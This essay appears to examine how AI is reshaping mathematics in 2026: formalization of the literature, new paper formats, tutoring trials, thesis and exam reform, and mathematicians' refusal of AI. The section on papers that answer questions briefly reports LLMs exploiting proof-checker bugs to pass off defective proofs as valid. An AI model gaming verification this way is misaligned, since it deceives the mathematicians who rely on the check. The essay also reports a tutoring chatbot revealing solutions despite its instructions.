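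The story begins with trends of 2026. Mathematicians post far more papers than before, especially in combinatorics, but fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a website where they help each other. By 2027 the best way to build a career is to have an AI pick conjectures, resolve them and check the work, which can yield several short papers a day. Most of these papers are read by nobody, even the people who post them. Mathematicians also stop talking about unfinished work, because a model can reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. Several of Litt's colleagues had told him that they had already stopped. From 2029 the models also build theories and propose conjectures. People direct computing power toward questions they like, and it is unclear who engages with the results or how anyone trains new mathematicians.

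Baker quotes Terence Tao on another way progress could suffer, which is close to the warning in the Fields medallists' statement. If an AI solves a problem too early, without showing how, people can miss the ideas they would have found by attempting it and digesting partial solutions. Tao thinks the effect could even be "a net negative" for mathematics.

Litt's story and the optimistic one differ mainly in what they assume about rewards. In Litt's, universities keep rewarding papers long after papers have stopped being evidence of expertise. Etingof and Gerovitch assume that the culture changes, and Litt's account of what happens otherwise is a strong argument for their reforms. When mathematics stalls in his story, human understanding stalls, and with it people's ability to tell fruitful theories from fruitless ones. The machines keep proving theorems and building theories, which would count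 as progress for anyone who cares only about the results. Someone who shares Thurston's view of mathematics will regard the stall in human understanding as the failure that matters.

The hopeful part of Litt's story has already come true. The story placed cheap and effective formalization in 2028, along with the repair of many gaps and errors in the literature. In May 2026 Meta claimed in a paper to have formalized 26 textbooks, but the code was full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by 9 November it could do so in 30 hours. Also in November, a startup called Axiom Math announced formalizations of four large bodies of work, and independent experts said they were satisfied with them.

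### The big cleanup

Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to find and fix five kinds of fault. An error is a false statement or an invalid step. A gap is a step that may well be true but that the author does not sufficiently justify. An obscure argument may be complete, but readers cannot reconstruct it without help. Conventions clash when authors use the same name for different things. For example, D₈ means the symmetries of a regular octagon in one book and the eight symmetries of a square in another. The literature may also contain the same result twice under different names. James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform in 1965, but Gauss had found essentially the same method around 1805.

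Formalization deals well with errors and gaps, because Lean accepts a proof only when every step is justified. It also exposes clashing conventions. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to formalize the literature on finite groups, lists a fault in which two sources define an object in equivalent ways but Lean does not recognize the definitions as the same. Someone must then prove them equivalent before a theorem about one can be applied to the other. Larger libraries need more of these equivalence proofs. Axiom turned the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry, from about 7,654 pages into some 16 million lines of Lean. The company's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the definitions must not "fight with each other".

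Obscure arguments can become more obscure in Lean, so Etingof and Gerovitch would add a readable exposition to each formal proof. To avoid rediscovering known results, mathematicians need a good search tool more than a proof checker. Bloom and Tao, for instance, proposed linking the Erdős problems to an encyclopedia of integer sequences, and volunteers had linked about 260 of them by the time of *Formalization of Erdős problems*. If two people find the same sequence in different problems, the encyclopedia can show them that they may be working on the same thing.

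The history of the classification of finite simple groups shows what a repair involves. A finite simple group is one that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, somewhat as a prime number cannot be factored. The theorem lists them all, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. To prove it, mathematicians assumed that some simple group was missing from the list, divided the possible forms of such a group into cases, and showed in each case that it could not exist. They announced the result in 1983. The proof ran to over 10,000 pages in 500 journal articles by more than 100 authors, according to Plus Magazine.

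One case, the quasithin groups, rested on a long manuscript that its author had never finished, so an unlisted simple group could have existed. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually reworked the whole case from scratch, which took nine years and more than 1,000 pages, and found no such group. In November 2026 Axiom formalized the entire classification, which no single person had fully understood, and reported 96 further errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, according to Quanta Magazine. Mathematicians had relied for four decades on a theorem that was true even though its published proof had dozens of errors.

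A similar case was settled in the same week. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected one grew to more than 500 pages. A formal check had confirmed the corrected proof by 10 November 2026.

Formalization sometimes shows that the theorem itself is wrong. Joseph Tooby-Smith of the University of Bath tried to formalize a widely cited 2006 physics paper that claims a condition guarantees stability in a model with two Higgs fields. He found a case that meets the condition but is not stable. Newsbomb's *Για πρώτη φορά, υπολογιστής εντοπίζει σφάλμα σε σημαντική μελέτη φυσικής*, a Greek news report, says he thinks the error seriously damages the paper but is unlikely to affect later work that cites it.

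Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran an AI system over more than 65,000 mathematics papers to look for errors. Among the fields it covered completely, dynamical systems had the highest share of papers with errors, at 11.4%, while category theory had 6.1%. The system also found errors in seven papers by Euler. These rates depend on how often the system was right, and a study of a different field gives some idea of that. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that experts examined 316 mistakes that a similar tool had flagged in published papers on AI and confirmed 83.2% of them, or about 263. If the same held in mathematics, the rate for dynamical systems would fall to about 9.5%, although errors that the system missed would push it up again.

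It is hard to tell from such counts how serious the errors are. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open-source language models, built a test of how well models find faults in research papers. Models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, because either can involve only a couple of symbols. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports that most gaps in proofs don't affect the main conclusions. Together with the classification, this suggests that the literature is more untidy than unsound. A cleanup would mostly save readers from each having to repair small faults themselves.

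Alice Barbora Tumpach, a researcher affiliated with Lille University, makes that case in Proofs and Prompts' *What AI can do for math*, published on 4 December 2026. Journals rarely print corrections, so she advises all mathematicians to run an AI model on their own papers and post corrected versions. She would also use AI to help referees spot gaps, to find related work that an author failed to cite, often by people with little reputation or few connections, and to catch authors who promise results in their abstracts but never prove them. When OpenAI released its manuscripts in October, Tumpach felt relief, because she expected that publication counts would no longer matter and she could take time to think deeply again.

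Tumpach's proposals carry different risks. If one flag in six is false, an author checking their own paper loses a few minutes on each false alarm, but a colleague whom a model wrongly labels an impostor could lose much more. A person should therefore confirm any such finding before repeating it. Tumpach also says she has no professional AI account. A cleanup that relies on authors' own subscriptions would reach well-funded mathematicians' papers first, although mathematicians like her might benefit most from better citations.

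*PaperFormalizer* is a fair example of how people and machines now divide this work. One AI agent maps how the statements in a paper depend on each other, and the system then looks for faults, proposes repairs and writes the Lean code. It consults the author when a statement has more than one possible reading or when a repair would substantially change a main result. Litt doubts that people will keep even this role, because he sees no reason why models couldn't learn to check that statements and definitions are formalized correctly. Of the four kinds of work that Etingof and Gerovitch foresee, machines have come closest to taking over the cleanup.

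### Papers that answer questions

In *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), a mathematician argues that anyone who reports a proof from an LLM has a duty to supply a formalization with it. The mathematician concedes that this would not guarantee that the proof is correct, partly because LLMs have found bugs in proof checkers that let them pass off defective proofs as valid.

*EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for research between economics and computer science, shows what an interactive companion might look like. A web page shows each statement of a paper beside its Lean version and a third text, which an AI model has translated back from the Lean code without seeing the paper. If the back-translation differs from the original, one of the translations probably contains an error. A reader records whether the statements match, and the library stores the verdict with the reader's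 name and the time. The developers found that most problems arise at this step. For example, the code may assume something that it should prove, and Lean will still accept it.

OpenAI's October release was also a new form of publication. It is a public repository whose history lists every correction and withdrawal. The company removed the papers with the sign error within a day, which a printed journal could not have done. Readers who cite a changing paper have to specify the version, and OpenAI published rules for revision and citation along with the manuscripts.

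A paper that works as a virtual agent would go further, using a language model equipped with the paper to answer questions such as whether a theorem holds without one of its hypotheses, or what the simplest example is. This could help with obscure arguments, since readers can keep asking until a step makes sense. But the model's answers could be wrong. When Lee asked ChatGPT about OpenAI's manuscripts, it dismissed at least one of the high-profile results as "a serious hallucination", according to Information Age. A virtual paper could partly address this problem by attaching a Lean proof to any new mathematical claim, or by stating that there is none.

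Recorded talks are the least novel of these formats, but only they show which steps of a proof needed thought and which were routine, because the author explains the proof at a blackboard and takes questions. Mathematicians could not find this information in the 166 pages on Navier–Stokes.

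## How should students learn mathematics when AI can solve the problems?

People need to be able to follow difficult arguments to explore new fields, interpret machine proofs and clean up the literature. Etingof and Gerovitch think students will still learn this skill by solving problems. They favour courses in which students discover a theory for themselves, with AI giving hints instead of solutions, and they would add oral examinations to supervised written ones. They would have graduate students specialize later, publish more slowly, and spend more time in seminars, reading groups and advanced courses led by faculty. A thesis would not have to prove a result for the first time.

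These proposals assume that students gain something from working out an answer that already exists, as teachers have always assumed about exercises. But AI now makes this work much easier to avoid, both for exercises and for many research problems.

### Discovering a theorem

Etingof and Gerovitch take as their model Alekseev's *Abel's Theorem in Problems and Solutions*, a book that grew out of a course Vladimir Arnold taught to Moscow school students in the 1960s. It leads readers through a long series of problems to Abel's theorem that no general formula using roots solves equations of degree five. A much shorter, similar sequence shows the method. To follow it, the student needs to know that multiplying complex numbers adds their angles.

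1. A number a travels once anticlockwise round the unit circle in the complex plane, starting and ending at 1. Follow the solution of x² = a that starts at x = 1. Where does it end?
2. Now a travels along a closed path A that avoids 0, then along another such path B from the same starting point, then backwards along A and backwards along B. Show that any square root, cube root or higher root of a ends where it started.
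3. Put three objects in a row. Move A swaps the first two places and move B swaps the last two. Do A, do B, undo A, undo B. Is every object back in its place?
4. If the coefficients of a cubic equation travel along suitable closed paths, any two of its three solutions trade places. Show that a formula for all cubics must contain a root inside another root.

In problem 1, squaring doubles the angle, so x turns half as far as a and ends at −1. In problem 2, the backward trips cancel the turning from the forward trips. In problem 3, the row abc becomes bac, bca, cba, then cab, so every object has moved.

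Problem 4 combines these results. The coefficients move along paths that swap the solutions as A and B swap the objects. After all four trips, a formula without nested roots must return to its starting value, by problem 2. But the solutions have moved, by problem 3, so the formula cannot give them. Tartaglia's rule for the cubic does have a square root inside a cube root. With five solutions, the same argument rules out formulas with any number of nested roots, which proves Abel's theorem.

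Suppose a student solves the first three problems and gets stuck on the fourth. One possible hint is to ask what the four trips do to each side of the supposed formula. The student would still have to apply problem 2 to one side and problem 3 to the other, and notice the contradiction. A full solution contains the same facts and takes two minutes to read, but the student no longer has to do the one step that combines the earlier problems. Hints can also give away too much. For problem 1, "squaring doubles the angle" is nearly the whole solution.

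Etingof and Gerovitch also want AI to supply clarifying examples and diagnostic problems. For this proof, a good diagnostic problem would ask whether the same argument shows that the quadratic formula needs nested roots. It doesn't, because two objects can only swap or stay put, so making any two such moves and then undoing them in the same order returns both objects to where they started. A student who had only memorized the proof might not see this.

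### Examinations

An oral examiner could ask the same question and follow up on the answer. Etingof and Gerovitch want better evidence of what students have mastered, and they do not expect technology to prevent all cheating. Glickenstein similarly advises departments not to rely on software that claims to detect AI-generated text. A ban on AI in homework works only if students obey it, so he considers changing the assessment more reliable.

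He would normally keep timed qualifying exams free of AI and devote perhaps 20 to 30 per cent of them to testing judgment, for example by asking students to find and repair the flaw in a proof. In an oral exam, students might have to read a line of notation aloud as a sentence, or say what they would try if their approach failed.

Giving each of 300 students a twenty-minute oral exam takes 100 hours of staff time. Asking each student about one homework problem for five minutes would take 25 hours, and might be enough to find out who cannot explain what they handed in. Written exams are still useful alongside oral ones, partly because oral exams raise the same problems of bias as job interviews.

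### Productive and premature offloading

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool. Koberda calls it productive when it removes drudgery or frees attention without weakening the competence that judgment depends on, and premature when doing the task is part of how a person would have acquired that competence. Whether a request is productive or premature can depend on who makes it. A professor who asks an AI model to animate the moving root in problem 1 saves time, but a student who asks for the same animation without ever having pictured the motion misses the point of the problem.

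In his conversation with Koberda, Kontorovich says it makes sense to use a forklift to load a truck, but not to lift weights at the gym. He compares solving an open problem or creating mathematics for a thesis to loading the truck, and doing homework to lifting the weights. Koberda replies that students in training have to get stronger and move the load at the same time. His objection matters most for a thesis, which is both research and an exercise. If AI proves the main lemma, the research may go faster while the student learns less.

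They also disagreed at first about whether students can tell when they are offloading work to AI too early. Kontorovich thought a student's conscience makes it obvious. Koberda suspected that people learn to recognize it by becoming mathematicians, and Kontorovich conceded the point. He added that he can quickly tell when his graduate students have copied an AI answer without arguing with it, because they have not considered the basic questions he asks the following week.

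Koberda proposes two modes of training. Students work in independent mode, without AI, whenever the aim is to develop or test an ability that AI could replace. In augmented mode, they may use AI freely, even aggressively. A student might spend a week on a lemma alone and then ask a model for shorter proofs, counterexamples to stronger versions and related papers. Koberda does not regard independent work as morally better. He admits that mathematicians don't yet know whether AI offers a shortcut to expertise, and that finding the right division between the modes will take evidence and years of experience.

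### Trials of AI tutors

Some evidence exists, mostly from schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the students practised in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which gave hints, and a third had only textbooks and notes.

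During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the students then worked without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss, but its advantage in practice did not carry over. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education* explains that GPT Tutor included input from teachers as well as hints, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the hints.

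In a more recent experiment, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited adults online and gave a random half of them a GPT-5 assistant for 11 fraction problems. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Among the 585 people analyzed, those who had been given the assistant solved 71% of these problems, and the others solved 77%.

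How people used the assistant seemed to matter more. Those who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who didn't use it solved 89%. People chose how to use the assistant, so motivation may explain part of the difference, though the groups had similar scores on a short test beforehand. In both studies, when people who had received hints worked alone, they did roughly as well as people who had no AI. Hints seem to have prevented harm, but not to have taught much more than ordinary practice.

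*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) found a larger benefit in a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. After a wrong answer, a pupil received a prewritten hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's LearnLM model, which asked guiding questions. No group received full solutions, and human tutors checked every message from the model before the pupil saw it. Pupils then answered the first question on the next topic correctly 56.2% of the time after a prewritten hint, 60.7% after a human tutor and 66.2% after LearnLM. LearnLM's advantage over prewritten hints is almost certainly not due to chance, but its advantage over human tutors could be. Google and Eedi were testing their own products.

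Guiding questions can also annoy students. The supervising tutors edited about a quarter of LearnLM's messages, most often to change the pace before a pupil lost patience. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), developers made their tutor give away the final answer 85.5% less often. Students then became less engaged, apparently because more of them kept asking for the answer.

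Full solutions can sometimes help students learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people practising mathematics, those who got worked solutions from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. A beginner may learn a method by studying a worked example, but a student who asks for the answer to an assigned problem skips the practice.

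*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reviews six experiments, in several subjects, that steered some learners toward using AI as a tutor. Four found higher scores on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, and two found no clear improvement. In the paper's own trial, 211 undergraduates had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use ordinary ChatGPT scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on a test a week later. That is encouraging, but the test covered facts and concepts, and a good explanation can teach those more directly than it can teach someone to construct a proof.

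### A proof course at Carnegie Mellon

The trial closest to the training of mathematicians took place in an undergraduate course on proof writing. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) gave 75 randomly chosen students early access to two AI tools, while 78 others got access only after the next exam. One tool was a chatbot instructed to ask guiding questions and avoid complete solutions. The other commented on a proof only after the student had submitted an attempt.

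Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On the next exam, which students took without AI, the early group scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for earlier results, a difference that could be due to chance. Students could use other AI systems for homework, so the trial measured the effect of these tools, not AI in general.

Later, when everyone had access, each additional 100 messages to the chatbot was associated with an exam score about 3 points lower, even after the researchers controlled for earlier scores and confidence. Requests for feedback on a submitted proof showed no such association. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend against using a chatbot as a tutor. Their evidence is weaker than a randomized comparison because students chose which tool to use, and struggling students may have used the chatbot more.

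The chatbot's instructions did not prevent students from getting answers. One student replied "I don't know, tell me" and then "Tell me the answer", and received more of the solution each time. Some hints were also wrong. Another student tried to count the five-card hands with exactly two jacks by choosing two jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each, which gives 6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480 hands. The correct number is 103,776, because the other three cards can share a rank. The chatbot suggested that the method counted some hands twice, but it missed 19,296 hands. Asking whether the method could produce a hand with two jacks and two kings would have helped the student find the mistake.

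A good hint thus depends on knowing both the answer and where the student went wrong. Teachers contributed to GPT Tutor, LearnLM had notes on common misconceptions, and the feedback tool at Carnegie Mellon had a model solution. Nobody has a model solution to an open problem unless an AI system has already solved it. The trials also used older models or lasted only minutes or weeks, and none followed people who were learning to do research. They support Koberda's case for doing some work without AI, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that students should attempt a problem before asking for help. The trials don't show how many months of a PhD should be free of AI.

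### What should a thesis contain?

Koberda's model of a PhD has five parts, four in the written thesis and one in the examination:

- a substantive mathematical contribution, in which proved propositions remain important
- an account of where the problem and the ideas came from, including approaches that failed
- a synthesis that places the contribution in its field and explains what others should learn from it
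- a description of what machines did, what the student checked and how, and where human judgment came in
- a defence that counts for more than it usually does now

At the defence, examiners might change a hypothesis and ask what fails, or ask the student to rebuild part of an argument or compare the approach with another. Koberda does not consider the defence infallible and wants examiners to weigh it with other evidence. Glickenstein adds that a student should be able to defend every mathematical claim in the thesis without help.

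Many theses would satisfy both Koberda's standard and Etingof and Gerovitch's, although the latter sounds much looser because it accepts other kinds of originality than a first proof. Hofer describes an example in *Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026). Alpöge and Claude had produced a long construction of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, which is a consistent way to describe the sphere with complex coordinates. On 29 September 2026, the mathematician Philip Engel posted a self-contained geometric construction and proof. His work reorganized the subject and suggested new questions, though it was not the first solution. Comparable work by a student would be a substantive contribution by Koberda's standard and original by Etingof and Gerovitch's.

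Etingof and Gerovitch differ with Koberda over a thesis that contains good questions and connections but no new theorem and no new proof of a known one. Koberda says a thesis should "ordinarily" contain a contribution, so he might allow an exception. His requirement makes students struggle with a hard problem, which he and Kontorovich consider the main way to develop agency. Etingof and Gerovitch's rule protects students from losing four years' work if a company posts a proof of their main theorem a month before they finish. Departments could get both benefits by requiring students to prove something substantial themselves without requiring them to be first.

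Kontorovich thinks the rest of the PhD need not change much. He describes a typical American PhD as two years of courses and examinations, two years of research and about nine months of writing. If AI shortens the writing, students could spend the time saved on the broader reading that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend. But writing a proof in full often exposes gaps in the author's understanding, so some of the time spent writing is useful.

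### The AI research lab

Etingof and Gerovitch's most concrete proposal is a small research group, led by a faculty member, for students with a similar background. The group meets to discuss a problem, and the students take notes. The leader then asks an AI model to respond to the notes. The students study the response together, with different people checking different parts, and write the resulting ideas into a shared document. They regularly revise the document in response to comments from each other, the leader and AI. Etingof and Gerovitch think this format could work from high school to graduate research, and would judge a group by both the mathematics it produces and how much its members grow.

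Imagine six students who want to know how many ways a whole number can be written as a sum of consecutive positive whole numbers, counting the number itself as one way. At the blackboard they find four ways for 15 (15, 7 + 8, 4 + 5 + 6 and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5), but only one each for 8 and 16. One of them notices that 15 has four odd divisors (1, 3, 5 and 15), while 8 and 16 have only one. The students write down their guess that the number of ways equals the number of odd divisors.

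The leader gives the notes to a model, which produces an argument. For each odd divisor d of n, take d consecutive numbers centred on n/d. Their average is n/d, so their sum is n. One student tests this on 15 and finds a fault. The divisor 15 gives the numbers from −6 to 8, which are not all positive. Another student sees that the numbers from −6 to 6 cancel and leave 7 + 8. The group writes the repaired argument into the shared document and adds that they still have to show that different divisors always give different sums and that no other sums exist. They take up both questions at the next meeting.

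The students think before anyone consults the model, so they can compare its answer with their own guess. Because the leader asks the questions, it is also harder for a student to keep asking the model for a solution, at least during meetings. But the students get little practice in questioning a model themselves.

Students who divide the checking can also miss a gap between their parts. Suppose one student checks that the sums that needed no cancelling are all different, and another does the same for the sums that needed cancelling. Both could report success without anyone asking whether a sum could appear in both lists. (It can't, because sums that needed no cancelling have an odd number of terms and the others have an even number.) In a long research argument, such a gap could easily go unnoticed. The leader could reduce the risk by asking one student to present the whole proof. Koberda's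 advice to rebuild an AI-assisted argument alone a few days later would also help, and would give the leader some evidence of each student's growth.

In their summary, Etingof and Gerovitch do not say who would pay for the AI or for the leader's time, which may cost more than the AI. They also do not say how to divide credit for a shared document. A student applying for a PhD may find it hard to show which ideas were theirs, although a leader who has watched the student think for a year could write an unusually well-informed recommendation letter.

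Hofer proposes that groups including graduate students check and discuss the manuscripts OpenAI released in October. Each member would first form their own view of a paper and start a private "research profile", a file of corrections, failed approaches and useful questions that an AI model can use in later work. The group would then share some of these views, including disagreements. Forming views separately first makes it less likely that everyone adopts the first interpretation they hear from the leader or the model. Hofer presents the profiles as an experiment and says mathematicians still have to test whether they help.

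### Duluth, summer 2026

There appear to be no published results from a lab of this kind, but the organisers of an established summer programme faced many of the same decisions in 2026. The University of Minnesota Duluth has run this research programme for undergraduates since 1977. In 2026, ten students spent nine weeks there, each working on an open problem in or near combinatorics and giving weekly talks at the board. Defant, Hodges and Kravitz, who helped run the programme, describe that summer in *All Quiet on the AI Front* (2026).

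A month before the students arrived, the organizers gave ChatGPT 5.4 Pro twenty candidate problems. It solved eight with little more prompting than "keep trying", and several of the solutions would have made excellent student papers. The organizers discarded the eight solved problems and used the rest, which were harder than usual, and some students were frustrated by their slow progress. The organizers later regretted discarding so many, because a student could have used an AI solution as a starting point. A lab would also have to choose whether to keep problems that AI can solve. Students can still learn to make a guess, check it and repair it when the answer is already known, as with the sums of consecutive numbers.

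The Duluth organizers decided against banning AI, partly because a ban would have damaged trust and they could not have enforced it fairly. They suggested that students think hard about a problem for about a day before asking AI for help, but encouraged them to use AI freely for finding papers, writing code and generating examples. They expected students to overuse AI, but only a minority used it often. Many students did not know how capable the best models were, and became more confident after an informal seminar on using them. Kontorovich opposes using course time to teach this because he thinks students easily learn prompting on their own, but the Duluth experience suggests that at least a short introduction is worthwhile.

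AI did most harm when students relied on it to decide what to work on. Some spent a lot of effort on unpromising conjectures that a model had suggested, and others gave up too soon because a model rated a problem as difficult. A few succeeded with approaches that a model had rated as unpromising. In a lab, the leader and the other students could challenge such advice before anyone spent a week following it, which is an advantage over working alone.

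Hodges also built an editing tool with Claude. It produced four lists of comments on a draft, covering typos, mathematical correctness, readability and organization. It did not rewrite anything, so students had to decide what to change. Drafts reached the human editors in better condition, and in at least one case the tool found a gap in a proof that a person might have taken weeks to notice. However, some students made every suggested change and reran the tool until it reported no errors. The organizers now think students should edit a draft as well as they can before using the tool. A lab that invites AI comments on its shared document could adopt the same rule.

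The programme's organizers wrote this report, which covers ten students and has no comparison group. Defant joined Axiom Math during the work that led to the article, and the company also gave money to the programme. For 2027, the organizers plan a weekly workshop on using AI and more open-ended projects, in which students choose the questions as well as answer them. The few they tried in 2026 worked well for students who liked that freedom and less well for those who wanted a definite goal. In later summers, they also hope to try projects designed to use AI. But they maintain that students who make no substantive use of it can be just as successful, and report that many of the 2026 students solved difficult problems with little or no help from it.

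## Can a mathematician refuse to use AI?

Some of the Duluth students worked without AI for a summer, and some mathematicians want to do so permanently. Etingof and Gerovitch mention "respecting those who choose not to use AI" in the abstract of their long text, but they write in the introduction that "there is no button to opt out".

A mathematician might refuse to use AI, to work with the companies that make it, or to accept a profession reorganized around it. Anyone with a secure job can stop using AI tomorrow, but no one person can keep journals, hiring committees and colleagues as they were in 2025. Etingof and Gerovitch mention the button just after describing how AI will change the whole profession, so they probably mean that nobody can escape those changes. They could believe this and still respect people who don't use AI.

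Many mathematicians object to AI companies more than to the technology. In August 2026 Michael Harris, who helped draft the Leiden Declaration, attended a number theory conference in Utah where almost everyone seemed to dislike the AI industry. Yet the four colleagues he had lunch with one day all subscribed to commercial AI services and used them in their research, he reports in Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*.

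The Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September 2026, offers its members two pledges. "Vegetarians" promise not to work for or with AI companies and not to use chatbots to write papers, lecture notes or books. "Vegans" also do without AI in all their research. According to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026), the association has more than 1,000 members. The headline is misleading, because only the vegans have given up AI in research altogether. Sam Raskin of Yale chose the vegetarian pledge because he was unsure about occasional use of AI for simple tasks.

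### What respect requires

Respect could mean only politeness, or it could affect who gets a job. Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to value a theorem equally whether or not AI helped prove it, and people who use AI will probably prove more theorems. One PhD student who answered the survey in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* avoids AI for fear of becoming worse at solving problems. The student says many others use it and have more publications, and doubts that people are honest about how much they use it.

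As an invented example, suppose a committee gives candidates up to 10 points for their papers and up to 10 for a long mathematical conversation. A candidate who uses AI gets 9 for papers and 6 for conversation. An abstainer with fewer papers but a deeper understanding gets 5 and 8. If papers have weight w and conversation has weight 1 − w, the AI user's total is 6 + 3w and the abstainer's is 8 − 3w, so the abstainer wins only if papers count for less than a third of the total weight. If the abstainer also gets 6 for conversation, the AI user wins whenever papers count at all. Valuing theorems equally therefore leaves abstainers a fair chance only if departments give conversation much more weight than papers and working without AI leads to better understanding.

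Departments can also show respect in ways that don't depend on this comparison. Another survey respondent has an adviser who expects heavy use of AI, which leaves less room for learning things slowly. A department could tell advisers not to require this, so that students could choose to use AI less and accept that they might publish less.

Abstainers can't control what readers think of their papers, though. Hadari and Koberda observe that even an honest AI-vegan paper now makes people ask whether AI could have done the same work, perhaps better, and whether writing such papers is a good use of resources. Max Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, recounts a case in which AI did do the same work in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*. Ronnie Cheng had finished a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, and gave the project to an AI system called Danus before releasing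 the paper. Danus produced an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's.

The experiment doesn't diminish what Cheng learned by writing the paper, but it matters to a funder who wants the theorem. Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at the California Institute of Technology, asks whether mathematicians have a duty to use AI if it would speed up progress. Chu borrows three cases from a friend, Marcel Goh. A doctor who could use AI to diagnose twice as many patients, and more accurately, ought to do so. The duty is much less clear for an office worker who could produce twice as much, or an artist who could finish a week's work in a day. Chu thinks most pure mathematicians resemble the office worker or the artist, because their theorems rarely affect anyone else directly.

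Some theorems turn out to be useful. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, and it later became important in cryptography. Since nobody can tell in advance which theorems will be useful, such cases give society a reason to support research in general, but they hardly oblige each mathematician to work as fast as possible.

### The case for refusing

Weinreich argues for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics, reasoning that mathematicians care more about solving problems than about having the solutions. Seminar organizers invite people to talk about their latest results, whether or not they are important, and a problem's importance often discourages mathematicians from competing over it. Weinreich compares mathematicians to athletes, whose job is to play well more than to win. On this view, a paper mainly certifies that its author has practised mathematics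 at the deepest level, which it can no longer do if AI may have written it.

Weinreich concludes that the best mathematicians will have to avoid AI to keep demonstrating their value to each other. But abstaining demonstrates nothing unless readers take the author's word for it. Weinreich also wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who don't use AI and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotion decisions, but departments would have to take candidates' word for it too. A department could test whether candidates can work without AI, perhaps by giving them an unfamiliar problem and a blackboard, but it still wouldn't know whether they use AI at home.

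Weinreich's plan for journals avoids this difficulty. Anyone could claim co-ownership of a paper, even after publication, by showing that they understand it as well as an author would, and some papers might have hundreds of co-owners. Checking the claims would take a long time, because explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. The plan would also weaken ownership culture more than anything in Etingof and Gerovitch's summary, because the first person to prove a theorem would no longer have an exclusive claim to it. Still, Weinreich, who firmly opposes AI, and Etingof and Gerovitch, who are excited by it, agree that credit should go to people who understand the mathematics.

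They disagree about interpreting AI's results. Weinreich compares this work to an old chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is guaranteed either a win and a loss or two draws, but deserves no credit for them. Terence Tao's published explanation of the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture reported ideas he had obtained from an AI model. The comparison is fair to someone who only passes on a model's explanation, but not to someone who can also answer new questions about it, which the novice could not do.

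Chu is less absolute, and accepts in *Mathematicians need to act* that mathematicians may decide to use LLMs, provided that they decide together. If 60% of the people in a field wanted to try LLMs on a famous conjecture, Chu would see nothing wrong with that, much as astronomers pool money for a telescope. But until mathematicians agree on norms, Chu wants them to refuse jobs, unpaid checking work and free subscriptions from AI companies, and to stop asking LLMs to prove new theorems. Chu calls this a moratorium in *The AI dissenter viewpoint*.

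Chu admits having no good theory of why it would be wrong to beat a colleague to a theorem with an LLM but acceptable to do so without one. The colleague loses as much either way. A better argument against using the LLM might be the one for fishing limits. One person proving a theorem by hand takes one problem from the common stock after months of work, but thousands of people with LLMs could, within a year, use up the problems that students need. This argument supports a limit that everyone observes, but it gives a mathematician much less reason to abstain alone, because others will take the problems anyway.

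Harris bases his argument on why people do mathematics. In "Knowledge Collapse", an essay for Boston Review, he calls mathematical research one of the few remaining examples of unalienated labour, roughly, work that people do for its own sake and whose product they don't surrender to an employer. He also calls mathematics a "gift economy" because its results must be free to share. In January 2026 the firm Handshake AI offered mathematicians in his department $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model, for about ten hours a week. Harris considers the offer a textbook case of alienated labour because the results would belong to the firm that commissioned the project.

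Zibrowius and Sussman would presumably reply that mathematics was never quite a gift economy, since it gives jobs to whoever proves a theorem first. Still, Harris gives a good reason to be wary of the companies. He doesn't reject AI altogether and praises small projects that use it without commercial products. One had Swiss public funding, and another used a hundred-line machine-learning program run on a laptop.

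### Could AI-free mathematics survive?

According to the Windows on Theory essay, AI-free mathematics probably couldn't survive as an academic field. Many great mathematicians, including Archimedes, Newton and Gauss, cared deeply about applications, and anyone who cares about them can't ignore what AI discovers. The essay also raises the practical question of whether an AI-free paper, under Weinreich's proposal, may cite a result that somebody proved with AI.

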